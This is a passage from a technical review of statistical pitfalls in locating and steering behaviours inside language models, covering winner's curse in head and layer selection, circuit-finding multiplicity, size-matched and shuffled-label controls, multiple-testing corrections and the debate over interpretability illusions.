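After choosing a site blindly, a researcher still has to decide how strongly to intervene, how many sites to include and when to stop collecting data. For example, five strengths, four numbers of heads, three thresholds and two ways of scaling the vector make 120 combinations. If none has a real effect and she reports the one that does best on the test prompts, her estimate will be too high by about 2.57 standard errors if the errors are independent, or 1.15 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8. With independent errors, the figure for choosing the best of 32 layers is 2.07. Eftekharizadeh avoided one of these choices by using edits whose size came from the data.

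The choice of threshold can greatly change how many heads are selected. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its score is above 0.1, which includes about 3–6% of heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is 31 to 61 heads, while a threshold of 0.5 would leave between one and eight. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which uses retrieval heads to train models, treats the threshold as an adjustable setting. A researcher who adjusts it until masking has a large effect has chosen the heads by outcome, even if she never changes the score.

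Gema and colleagues calculate how many heads to ablate to harm retrieval most relative to other tasks. Because they pick this number from the results, the difference between retrieval and the other tasks at that number will tend to be slightly too large. They also plot the results for other numbers of heads, so readers can see how much the difference depends on this choice.

A stopping rule can raise the false positive rate even when a researcher tests only one site at one strength. If the researcher checks for significance after each of five equal batches of prompts and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, a site with no effect will appear significant about 14% of the time.

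### How far conclusions move when the settings change

A circuit is a set of connections between components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by cutting the other connections and checking how much of the behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the result is highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of how researchers cut those connections.

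Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, extended this to seven kinds of choice at once. The study used GPT-2 small on one task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It varied:

- the rule for scoring connections
- the values that replace cut connections
- the corrupted prompts
- the outcome measure
- the threshold that decides the circuit's size
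- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that picks the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring rules crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. For each of the other 7,561 combinations, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

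The most common claim was a distributed circuit in early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%). The table shows how often two combinations led to different claims.

| What was compared | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 73.2% |
| Combinations with the same outcome measure | 59.4% |
| Claims about layers only | 57.3% |
| Claims about layers only, circuits of the same size | 27.1% |
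| The same for random circuits | 38.2% |

Much of the headline figure of 73.2% is due to circuit size, which depends largely on the settings. The 27.1% figure is more informative because it compares where the behaviour happens in the network for circuits of the same size. It is lower than the figure for random circuits, so the methods do better than chance, but two competent researchers could still easily disagree about which layers are involved.

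More prompts wouldn't settle this disagreement. When Mahale compared only combinations with the same random seed, the rate fell from 73.2% to 73.1%, so the random choice of prompts made almost no difference. A researcher could try many settings, publish the most striking circuit, and confirm it on held-out prompts. Her estimate would avoid the winner's curse, but readers still wouldn't know that other reasonable settings give a different answer.

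The study covers only one small model and one task. Its threshold discarded 13 of 3,960 combinations for one outcome measure and 3,083 for another, so just over half of the surviving circuits come from a single measure. The scoring rules also estimate effects from gradients of the outcome, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of site would vary if it were made without using the outcome. A researcher who chose her site that way would still have to pick the replacement values, the corrupted prompts and the outcome measure.

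Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits differed, but connections found with one set of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

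Mahale tested whether this could explain the disagreement in GPT-2 small and found that it couldn't, because the circuits agreed only slightly more often than chance on which examples they got right. The two studies used different tasks and varied different things, so both may be correct. Makou and colleagues also found that keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

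### Auditing a study

A reader can check for all of these leaks by going through a study's choices one at a time:

1. List every choice that could have gone differently, including the prompts, positions, sites, direction, strength, thresholds, replacement values, outcome measure and stopping rule.
2. Beside each choice, write down what the researchers could already see when they made it: activations, the target continuation, the model's ordinary output, or the effects of interventions.
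3. If they had seen effects, check whether the same prompts produced the reported figure. If so, count the options they tried and treat the figure as too high.
4. If they used the target or the output, check whether the claim is limited to the prompts and positions that this choice left in.
5. If the paper doesn't give the order of events, write "unknown". A dated plan or a frozen version of the code can settle the question.

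Here is the audit for Gema and colleagues' experiment on retrieval heads.

| Choice | Information used | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Trials for scoring heads | Target and output, since the response had to contain over half of the right answer | The heads come from successful retrieval only |
| Steps within a trial | Target and output, since the model had to write a correct token | The score ignores steps that lead to a wrong word |
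| Heads | Target, through the right answer's logit | Some effect on the answer is to be expected |
| Trials for the test | Held-out trials | The choice of heads causes no winner's curse |
| Best number of heads | Effects on the reported tasks | The difference at that number is slightly too high |

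## What the comparison interventions must match

Suppose a researcher has avoided all of these leaks. She chose a head from activations alone, froze every setting, and found that ablating it lowers accuracy by 16 points on new prompts. This is an unbiased estimate of the ablation's effect. But she can't yet conclude that the head carries the landmark's identity, because the drop could also come from the size of the change she made.

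Many scores based on activations are higher for heads with large activations. Suppose a researcher ranks heads by how much their output differs between Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. If a head's output vectors are all eight times the usual length, its differences will also be eight times as large, including those due to chance. Removing such a large vector also disturbs the later layers, whatever the vector represents.

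Pandey (2026) encountered this preference in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false belief. Pandey ranked heads by the length of the difference in their outputs, once for sycophancy and once for a task about true and false statements. In Gemma-3-27B, the output vectors of first-layer heads were about 100 times as long as those in other layers, and these heads dominated the ranking. Eight of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks, far more than expected by chance. But the top 20 heads' output directions on the two tasks were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.06, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 in six other models. Pandey therefore excluded Gemma-3-27B from the head-by-head analysis.

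### Two irrelevant heads of different size

Suppose neither the selected head nor a random comparison head carries any information about the landmark. The selected head writes a vector 8 units long and the random head a vector 1 unit long, in directions that vary from prompt to prompt for unrelated reasons. Removing a vector of length $L$ shifts the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by a random amount, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $0.25L$. If the model prefers the right answer by 2 logits on every prompt, it gets a prompt wrong when the shift is below −2:

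$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-2}{0.25\,L}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $L = 8$ this is $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.16$, and for $L = 1$ it is practically zero. Accuracy falls from 100% to 84% without the selected head and stays at 100% without the random one. More prompts would only make the misleading 16 points more precise.

### Five controls in order of strictness

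The table assumes that each control keeps the matches in the rows above it.

| Control | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites of equal number | Removing any few sites does this much damage | The selected sites are in a fragile part of the network |
| Sites of the same kind in the same layers | That part of the network is fragile | The selected sites write larger vectors |
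| Sites that write vectors of similar size | The selected sites write more on average | The edits differ in size on particular prompts |
| Edits of equal size on every prompt | The tested edit is larger | The selection rule finds effective edits whatever the labels |
| The whole selection rerun on shuffled labels | The rule favours effective sites regardless of the labels | The labels go together with some other difference between the prompts |

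In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) used the first two controls on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang picked the five heads with the largest ablation effects on 100 prompts and tested them on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for 1,000 sets with as many heads from each layer as the chosen five. Only 5% of the layer-matched sets exceeded 0.098. The choice of layers therefore explains little of the effect.

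Neither control matched the heads on size, and intervening on the five heads may also harm the model in general. The effect on copying was 0.139 larger than the effect on arithmetic, but about 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large. In a bigger run that Huang had committed to beforehand, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. A researcher who claims that a head serves one task therefore needs to test a second task as well as compare the head with matched heads.

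Matching on kind and layer matters because edits of the same size can do very different amounts of damage in different places. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied an image-recognition model that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. A change of about 19% of the residual stream's size lowered accuracy by 0.58 percentage points at one attention block and by 0.08 at one Mamba block. In each stage of this model, all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a block's kind from the effect of its position.

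### Matching the size of what heads write

Pandey's score for a head is

$$w = \lVert W_O(\bar v^{+} - \bar v^{-})\rVert$$

where $\bar v^{+}$ and $\bar v^{-}$ are the head's average outputs on prompts where the user states a wrong or a right answer, and $W_O$ is the matrix that converts them into what the head writes to the residual stream. Pandey kept the heads that ranked near the top for both sycophancy and the true-or-false task. In Gemma-2-2B these were 13 of 208 heads. Setting them to zero raised the rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%.

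This makes general damage an unlikely explanation in Gemma. The same check is uninformative in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy was 50% before and after. Guessing would also give about 50% on these questions, so accuracy had little room to fall.

Pandey controlled for size by zeroing random heads whose $W_O$ matrices had the same norm (a measure of overall size) as those of the selected heads. The table gives the change in the logit difference after zeroing each set.

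| Model | Selected heads | Size-matched heads | Random heads of equal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

In Gemma, Qwen and Llama, the size-matched heads had little effect compared with the selected ones. In Mistral, they had about two-thirds of the selected heads' effect, which a comparison with ordinary random heads would not have shown. Pandey concludes that the control rules out size as the explanation, but this is too strong for Mistral because the remaining difference is only about 0.15 and has no reported interval.

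Matching heads on $W_O$ is also imprecise, because a head's output depends on the input to $W_O$ as well as on the matrix. Two heads with equal matrices can write vectors of very different lengths, so matching on the average length of the written vectors would be closer. Matching on the score itself is impossible near the top of the ranking, because heads with equally high scores would have been selected too.

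Sometimes no other single site writes a vector as long as the selected site's. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which ablates sparse-autoencoder features, then adds random features to the control set until their combined contribution is as long as the one under test. The individual lengths can't just be added, because two vectors of lengths 3 and 4 have a combined length of 7 if they point the same way but 5 if they are at right angles. The resulting control set matches the tested set in combined length but may contain more features.

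### Matching every edit

A researcher can avoid the search for similar heads by making the control edit at the same site. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its average and recorded how this changed the residual stream. In a second run, they added the same change with its entries shuffled. Shuffling keeps the change's length at every position of every image but breaks its connection to what the block computed.

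Over the 12 blocks of the smallest MambaVision model, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount (the 90% interval for the difference was −0.044 to 0.016). Most of the damage came from the size and place of the change rather than its content. In DeiT-Small, a model with only attention blocks, the real ablation was worse than the shuffled one by up to 4.2 points, so the test can detect an effect of content when there is one.

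A single shuffle can be misleading. For the first block of another attention model, Swin-T, the real ablation appeared 1.65 points worse than the shuffled change with one shuffle, but the average difference over ten shuffles was 0.32 points. The shuffled change can also do more damage than the real one, since it may move large values into entries that are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it reduced performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation reduced it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of random entries, which leaves every entry's size unchanged.

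When researchers edit several blocks at once, they also have to consider how the edits add up. Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision reduced performance by 20.6 points. Shuffling each block's change separately reduced it by 4.2 points, but using the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage reduced it by 7.8, because changes that pointed in similar directions still do after a shared shuffle.

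The same issue arises when an edit covers several token positions. Changes of length 3 and 4 at two positions have the same total Euclidean length as a change of 5 at one position and none at the other. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) therefore matches the size of edits both in total and at each position, to within 0.1%.

### An effect on every prompt that barely beats random edits

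*Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) matched edits prompt by prompt. An attention sink is an early token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention even when it doesn't matter to the current prediction. Yang and Song treated the activations of all tokens after a layer as a matrix $H$ and changed its singular values, which measure how much the activations vary along the matrix's main directions. They used training prompts to learn a pattern of changes that they expected to affect later sinks.

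They compared this pattern with 64 random ones. For each prompt and pattern, a search adjusted the strength until the relative size of the edit,

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert H' - H\rVert}{\lVert H\rVert}$$

was within 0.0005 of its target. The target was 0.025 in the main test on GPT-OSS. There, sink strength was 0.056 higher when they applied the learned pattern than when they applied its opposite. The difference was positive on all 30 prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.050 to 0.063.

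The learned pattern's effect, at 0.0563, was only just outside the middle 95% of the random patterns' effects, which ranged from −0.0554 to 0.0555. The two-sided p-value of 0.046 implies that two of the 64 random patterns had effects at least as large. Without this comparison, the evidence would look much stronger. The effect was consistent across 30 prompts, but a random pattern can have a consistent effect too. In GLM-Z1, the learned pattern stood out somewhat more, with an effect of −0.0153 against a random range of −0.0121 to 0.0095.

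Yang and Song chose layer 10 for GPT-OSS because, of the three layers they tried in a pilot on six prompts, the learned pattern had its largest effect there. They then kept that layer for a test on 30 new prompts, so selecting it didn't inflate the estimated effect. But they didn't select the best layer for each random pattern. Even if the learned pattern were no better than a random one, using its best layer would give it an advantage that new prompts can't remove. In the worst case, with independent and equally sensitive layers, the p-value would be about 0.13 instead of 0.046. If layer 10 is the most sensitive layer for every pattern, 0.046 is correct.

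Edits of equal size can also have different effects on later layers. When Yang and Song edited one or two layers earlier, the resulting change at layer 10 was at least as large as the direct edit, but it pointed in a different direction, and its effect on layer 11 collapsed or changed sign.

### Rerunning the selection on shuffled labels

In the strictest control, the researcher repeats the entire selection procedure with shuffled labels. She randomly reassigns the labels that say which landmark each prompt contains, recalculates every head's score, and ablates the highest-scoring head on the test prompts. She does this 99 times. If ablating the head selected with the real labels has a larger effect than all 99 of these ablations, the p-value is 0.01.

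In the example with two irrelevant heads, the rule would usually pick the larger head even with shuffled labels, because chance differences in its output are also eight times as large. The controls would then show the same 16-point drop, and the researcher would see that her rule had only found a large head. For the attention-sink study, a full rerun would give every shuffled pattern its own pilot and choice of layer. Eftekharizadeh's shuffled-label control kept the layer fixed, so it was only a partial rerun, but it still reproduced most of one effect.

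If real and shuffled labels select the same head, the labels weren't needed to find it, but the head may still matter. If the head selected with real labels clearly outperforms the heads selected with shuffled labels, that doesn't prove it represents the landmark. When the Eiffel Tower prompts are also longer, only the real labels separate long prompts from short ones, so the head may represent length instead.

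### Controls chosen because they had no effect

A researcher who chooses where to intervene without using the outcome can still bias the comparison by using the outcome to choose her controls. Suppose a model has 100 heads. Ablating any one of 30 heads lowers accuracy by 2 points, ablating any of the other 70 has no effect, and the effects add up. She selects ten heads using a score that is unrelated to these effects. On average, three of the ten matter, so ablating all ten lowers accuracy by 6 points. Ablating ten random heads from the other 90 would also lower it by 6 points on average, which shows that the score is useless. But if she first tests every head and draws her controls only from the 70 without a significant effect, ablating the controls doesn't lower accuracy, and the score appears to have a 6-point advantage. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this bias, because the control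 heads really are less important than typical heads.

Excluding only the heads under test is much safer. Huang's layer-matched sets do this, so other heads with large effects can still be drawn.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) had models continue patterns of arbitrary words, such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first. Wessel saved the activations of significant heads on prompts with ten examples and copied them into prompts with none. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the activations of 16 of the 208 heads raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 56%. Copying those of 16 control heads, sampled only from the heads that were not significant, gave an accuracy of 0.5%.

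The steps used these data:

- Wessel found the significant heads from patching effects on 200 pairs of prompts per condition, keeping only pairs that the model answered correctly.
- The same measurements determined which heads could serve as controls.
- Wessel measured the gain in accuracy on 200 pairs of source and target prompts per rule.

Wessel doesn't explicitly say that the first and last sets are disjoint, but overlap is probably not a serious problem, because the words were drawn at random from a large vocabulary and the final target prompts contained no examples. The significance threshold accounted for the number of heads. In each of 5,000 rounds, Wessel randomly flipped the signs of the effects and recorded the largest average effect of any head. A head counted as significant only if its actual average effect exceeded 95% of these maxima.

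The restricted pool can't plausibly explain a gap between 56% and 0.5%. Across both rules, 29 heads were significant, so 16 heads drawn from all 208 would include about two of them. Even the groups of seven and nine significant heads reached only 31% and 17.5% when Wessel copied each group alone. But the control supports only the claim that the 16 heads do more than heads already found to have no clear effect.

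Patching the control heads also changed accuracy. With one example in the target prompt, Gemma's accuracy on ABA was 16.5% without patching, 87.5% with the significant heads patched and 9% with the control heads patched. The gain from the significant heads is 71 points over the unpatched model but 78.5 over the control. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the control heads raised accuracy from 59.5% to 66.5%, so the gain is smaller when measured against the control. Wessel reports all three accuracies, so readers can calculate either difference.

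## Choosing by outcome and correcting for it

The most direct way to find where to steer a model is to try edits at different sites and see which ones change the output. Choosing a site by how well a behaviour can be read from its activations can lead researchers to the wrong part of the network. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Probes detected high-stakes situations best at layer 20 and sycophancy best at layer 19, but steering had its largest effect at layers 6 to 10 for both. The best layers for detection and steering coincided only for deception, at layer 12 for detection and layers 11 to 15 for steering.

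A researcher who picks the site with the largest measured effect will overestimate that effect, but statisticians have several ways to correct the estimate. If she picks a weak site using a rule that ignores the outcome, no statistical correction can increase the site's effect. This difference is the strongest argument for choosing by outcome.

### Testing on fresh prompts

The simplest correction is to test all the sites on one set of prompts, choose the best one, and measure its effect again on another set. The chance variation that favored the chosen site in the first set doesn't carry over to the new prompts, so the second measurement is unbiased. But splitting the prompts makes the measurement less precise. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, the standard error is 0.010 with 100 prompts and 0.014 with 50. The choice of site also gets worse, because the researcher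 ranks the sites on only half of the data.

Cross-fitting recovers some of this loss. She chooses a head on the first half of the data and tests it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. If she chooses a different head on each half, the average measures how well the procedure works rather than what either head does.

Splitting the data also works only if the measurements in the second half are unbiased. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 management papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two used a predictive model to estimate the outcomes of decisions that nobody had made. They then simulated matching refugees to cities in a setting where no matching could raise employment above random assignment. The usual method still gave estimated gains of about 60%.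 They show that training the evaluation model on separate data doesn't reliably prevent this, because the model's errors can be systematic.

Estimating effects from gradients can introduce an error that fresh prompts don't remove. Suppose none of 1,024 heads has an effect, and the gradient method misjudges each head by a fixed amount, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across heads. The top head will then appear to have an effect of about 0.065, however many fresh prompts are used. Patched runs avoid this problem because they measure the effect directly, so a researcher can use gradients to choose a head but needs patched runs for the final test.

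### Testing every site with a stricter threshold

She can also test every site on all the prompts and require stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. For a one-sided test, this raises the threshold from 1.64 standard errors to about 3.90 with 1,024 heads, 4.42 with 10,240 combinations of head and position, and 5.21 with all 523,776 pairs of heads. The threshold rises slowly, so searching more sites reduces statistical power less than one might expect. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary if the errors are correlated, but Wessel's random sign flips, described earlier, can account for the correlations.

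*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for multiple tests, the analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Several directions in its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at $p < 0.05$.

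The paper describes these correlations as the easy case, which probably wouldn't survive a correction. A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. A stricter threshold wouldn't necessarily remove this result, because random activations can preserve information about the input words. Comparing the probe's accuracy on a trained network and a random one shows how much that accuracy depends on training.

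The stricter threshold limits false positives, but the measured effects of heads that pass it are still too large on average. With a standard error of 0.010, a head with a true effect of 0.03 passes the threshold of 3.90 standard errors in about 19% of samples, and its measured effect in those samples averages 0.044. To avoid overstating the effect, the researcher can report the measured effect minus 3.90 standard errors as a lower bound. All 1,024 such bounds are correct together in at least 95% of samples, so the bound for the head with the largest measured effect is correct at least that often.

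### Conditioning on the selection

Conditional inference also keeps all the prompts. It treats the winner's measurement as a draw that had to beat the runner-up. Suppose the errors are independent and normal with standard error $s$, and the runner-up measured $c$. If the winner's true effect is $\theta$, its measurement $X$ follows a normal distribution with everything below $c$ cut off:

$$P(X > x \mid X > c) = \frac{1-\Phi\big((x-\theta)/s\big)}{1-\Phi\big((c-\theta)/s\big)}$$

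One corrected estimate is the value of $\theta$ that makes this probability one half at the measured $x$. The table gives this estimate for a winner measured at 0.050 with a standard error of 0.010.

| Runner-up's measured effect | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 0.045 | 0.039 |
| 0.049 | −0.018 |

The estimated effect needs almost no correction when one site clearly beats the others, but when the top sites are nearly tied, the corrected estimate can fall far below any effect the researcher measured and even change sign. Near ties are likely in a layer sweep because interventions on the residual stream after neighbouring layers often have similar effects.

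### Matching the correction to the purpose

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares such corrections in simulated experiments, mainly with two treatments. It distinguishes three quantities that a researcher might want to keep small. Suppose the best site has a true effect of 0.10, but the sweep picks a site with a true effect of 0.08 and a measured effect of 0.13. The selective winner's curse is the measured effect minus the chosen site's true effect, or 0.05. The global winner's curse is the measured effect minus the best site's true effect, or 0.03. The regret is the loss from picking the wrong site, which is the difference between the two true effects, or 0.02.

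A researcher who reports a head's contribution needs to remove the selective winner's curse from the estimate. If the goal is only to make steering work, the researcher should care about regret, and a better estimate for the same site can't reduce it.

No method did best in every simulation. Cross-fitting removed bias best when the treatments were similar, and the uncorrected estimate did best when one treatment was much better than the other. For moderate differences, methods that resample the data often had the lowest average squared error. Berman and colleagues also tested a hybrid form of conditional inference that limits how wide the intervals get near ties, but found them still wider than necessary. Removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable, so a corrected result may no longer show clearly that the winner beats the default.

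The methods also differ in how often they detect a real effect. Suppose only one of 1,024 heads matters, the errors are independent, and the researcher has 100 prompts. The table gives the probability that she picks this head and finds a significant effect in a one-sided 5% test.

| Method | True effect 0.03 | True effect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose on 50 prompts, test on 50 | 10% | 59% |
| Test every head on all 100, threshold 3.90 | 19% | 87% |
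| Blind rule that picks this head, test on all 100 | 91% | over 99% |

The last row assumes that the blind rule finds the right head. To do as well as testing every head, the rule would have to find that head about 20% of the time if the effect is 0.03, and 87% of the time if the effect is 0.05. Blind selection therefore helps most when effects are weak and the researcher has a good idea of where to look. A corrected sweep will usually find strong effects anyway.

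### Two steering studies that sweep layers

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, and divided the examples for each behaviour into three parts. Raj calculated the steering vectors on the first part and chose the layer on the second, by sweeping all layers at strengths of +1 and −1 and then trying nine strengths at each of nine layers around the best one. Raj then chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj used the third part only for the final test, and did not choose again if the test failed.

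The effects on the second and third parts had a rank correlation of 0.945, so they kept nearly the same order. This doesn't measure inflation, since the correlation would be the same if every effect had shrunk by a fifth. The effects on the third part have no winner's curse in any case.

Staying within the limits was harder. Only 37.5% of the interventions passed both the behaviour and the benchmark tests on new data when the limit was 1 point, compared with 72.7% when it was 3 points. Some of these failures may not reflect real harm, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% interval to stay within the limit. If an edit switches 4% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the interval extends about 1 point below the estimate. An edit with no true effect on accuracy would then fail the 1-point limit about half the time.

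Bajwa and Poesio also kept their choice of layers separate from their final tests. On the training examples, they looked for the five consecutive layers where steering had the largest total effect. For this search, they steered with the difference between average activations, which was also one of three directions they later compared. They disclose that this mildly biases the comparison towards that direction. Testing on new examples can't remove the bias, because the chosen layers may really suit that direction better than they suit the other two. A separate search for each direction would have made the comparison fairer.

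Their sweep also depended on how they measured success. They asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour, and measured how far steering changed its answer. Steering usually shifted these answers but had little effect on the text the model wrote itself. In one case, steering towards sycophancy at strength 1 on maths questions moved those answers in the wrong direction but raised another model's sycophancy rating of the written replies from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10. Those replies were also much less coherent. A sweep scored on written replies might have picked different layers.

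### A selector that learns from outcomes

The best layer on average may be wrong for many individual prompts. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, therefore trained a small network to choose a layer for each prompt. This is the single-layer version of W2S. For each of 13 behaviours, they had 1,000 examples. On 40% of the examples, they steered at each layer in turn and recorded which one worked best. The small network learned to predict that layer from a numerical summary of the prompt's text. They used another 10% of the examples for validation and the remaining half for testing.

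They measured success by the slope of the model's preference for the desired answer as steering strength increased. With a standard steering vector, using the selector instead of a fixed layer raised the slope from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama-2-7B-Chat (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (12%). Choosing the best layer for every prompt would have raised it by 55% and 86% on average, so the selector captured only part of the possible gain.

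The selector uses only a new prompt's text to choose a layer, but it still depends on outcomes because it learned its rule from measured effects. A separate OpenAI model produced the summary of the text, and this summary worked better than early activations from the steered model. The selector can therefore be useful for steering while revealing little about where the steered model represents a behaviour.

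### What blindness adds when the test prompts are new

Both approaches can give an unbiased estimate on new prompts, so avoiding the winner's curse is no longer a reason to prefer blind selection. One remaining advantage of blind selection is that it leaves more data for testing. Raj had 340 examples for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and used 204 for the steering vectors, 68 for choosing and 68 for the final test. If Raj had chosen both where to intervene and how strongly without measuring effects, the final test could have used 136 examples, which would have reduced the standard error by 29%.

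This matters less when researchers can generate thousands of prompts from templates. Calculating a blind score on other prompts is also safer, as described earlier, but those prompts need no outcome measurements.

A blind rule might also discourage repeated searching, but only freezing the choice of site prevents it. Freezing works whether or not the rule is blind, and Raj froze a site chosen by outcome. If a site fails on the held-out prompts and the researcher tests the runner-up on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the search. With five independent attempts on sites that have no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 23%.

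The most important argument against choosing a site by outcome is that the search favours any site that produces the desired answer, even if the model doesn't normally use that site.

### Directions that work by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which first appeared in 2023, showed how this can happen when researchers search over directions. They give a toy network that copies a number $x$ through three units:

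$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network uses only $h_3$. $h_1$ changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch changes the output by using the difference in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, which the network never does itself, so the patch only seems to have found where the network stores $x$.

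They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the sentence-completion task with Mary and John described earlier. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it gives the desired answer, to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which wasn't part of the known circuit for this task, and separately the residual stream after that layer. The table gives results on prompts they hadn't used for training. A reduction of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer preferred the right name.

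| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

An MLP has about four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions, so changing its activations along many directions has no effect on later layers. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that lies along these disconnected directions, most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared. The residual-stream direction passed the same test. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

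New prompts can't settle this question, because the 46.7% is a real effect of the patch and they would only measure it more precisely. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this effect that the MLP normally carries the order of the names. A researcher can test that conclusion by patching the whole component, removing the disconnected part and repeating the search with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the general problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well.

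### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that such directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that the proposed test can also reject good directions. In the toy network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction also seems to fail.

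This calculation depends on the length of the vector, which is normally 1 when patching along a direction. Rescaling the connected part to this length makes the output exactly 5 and removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the discrepancy larger. Their broader objection still holds for this network, because the test can't identify the correct direction with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the correct and misleading directions both give 5. Without it, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and so looks better than the correct one.

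They also point out that the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find any structure. In their own study of another model, the comparable figure was around 85%. The low figure is a good reason not to accept the MLP direction as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues reply that a 46.7% reduction is large for one component. The longer version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), concedes that calling the direction illusory can be tenuous. Even if "illusory" is the wrong word, a large effect along a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

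A blind rule gives some protection here. In the toy network, the difference between the average activations for two groups of inputs has no $h_2$ component, because $h_2$ is always zero. A probe could still give $h_2$ some weight, since that weight doesn't affect the fit, but a ridge penalty would set it to zero. A blind rule might instead choose $h_1$, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Patching $h_1$ would then produce a null result rather than a convincing false explanation.

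The protection matters mainly for searches over directions, because a patch that replaces a whole component can't separate the directions inside it in this way. A researcher who chooses by outcome can also reduce the risk by searching for directions in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advise, because later layers can't bypass it.

### Localisation and editing

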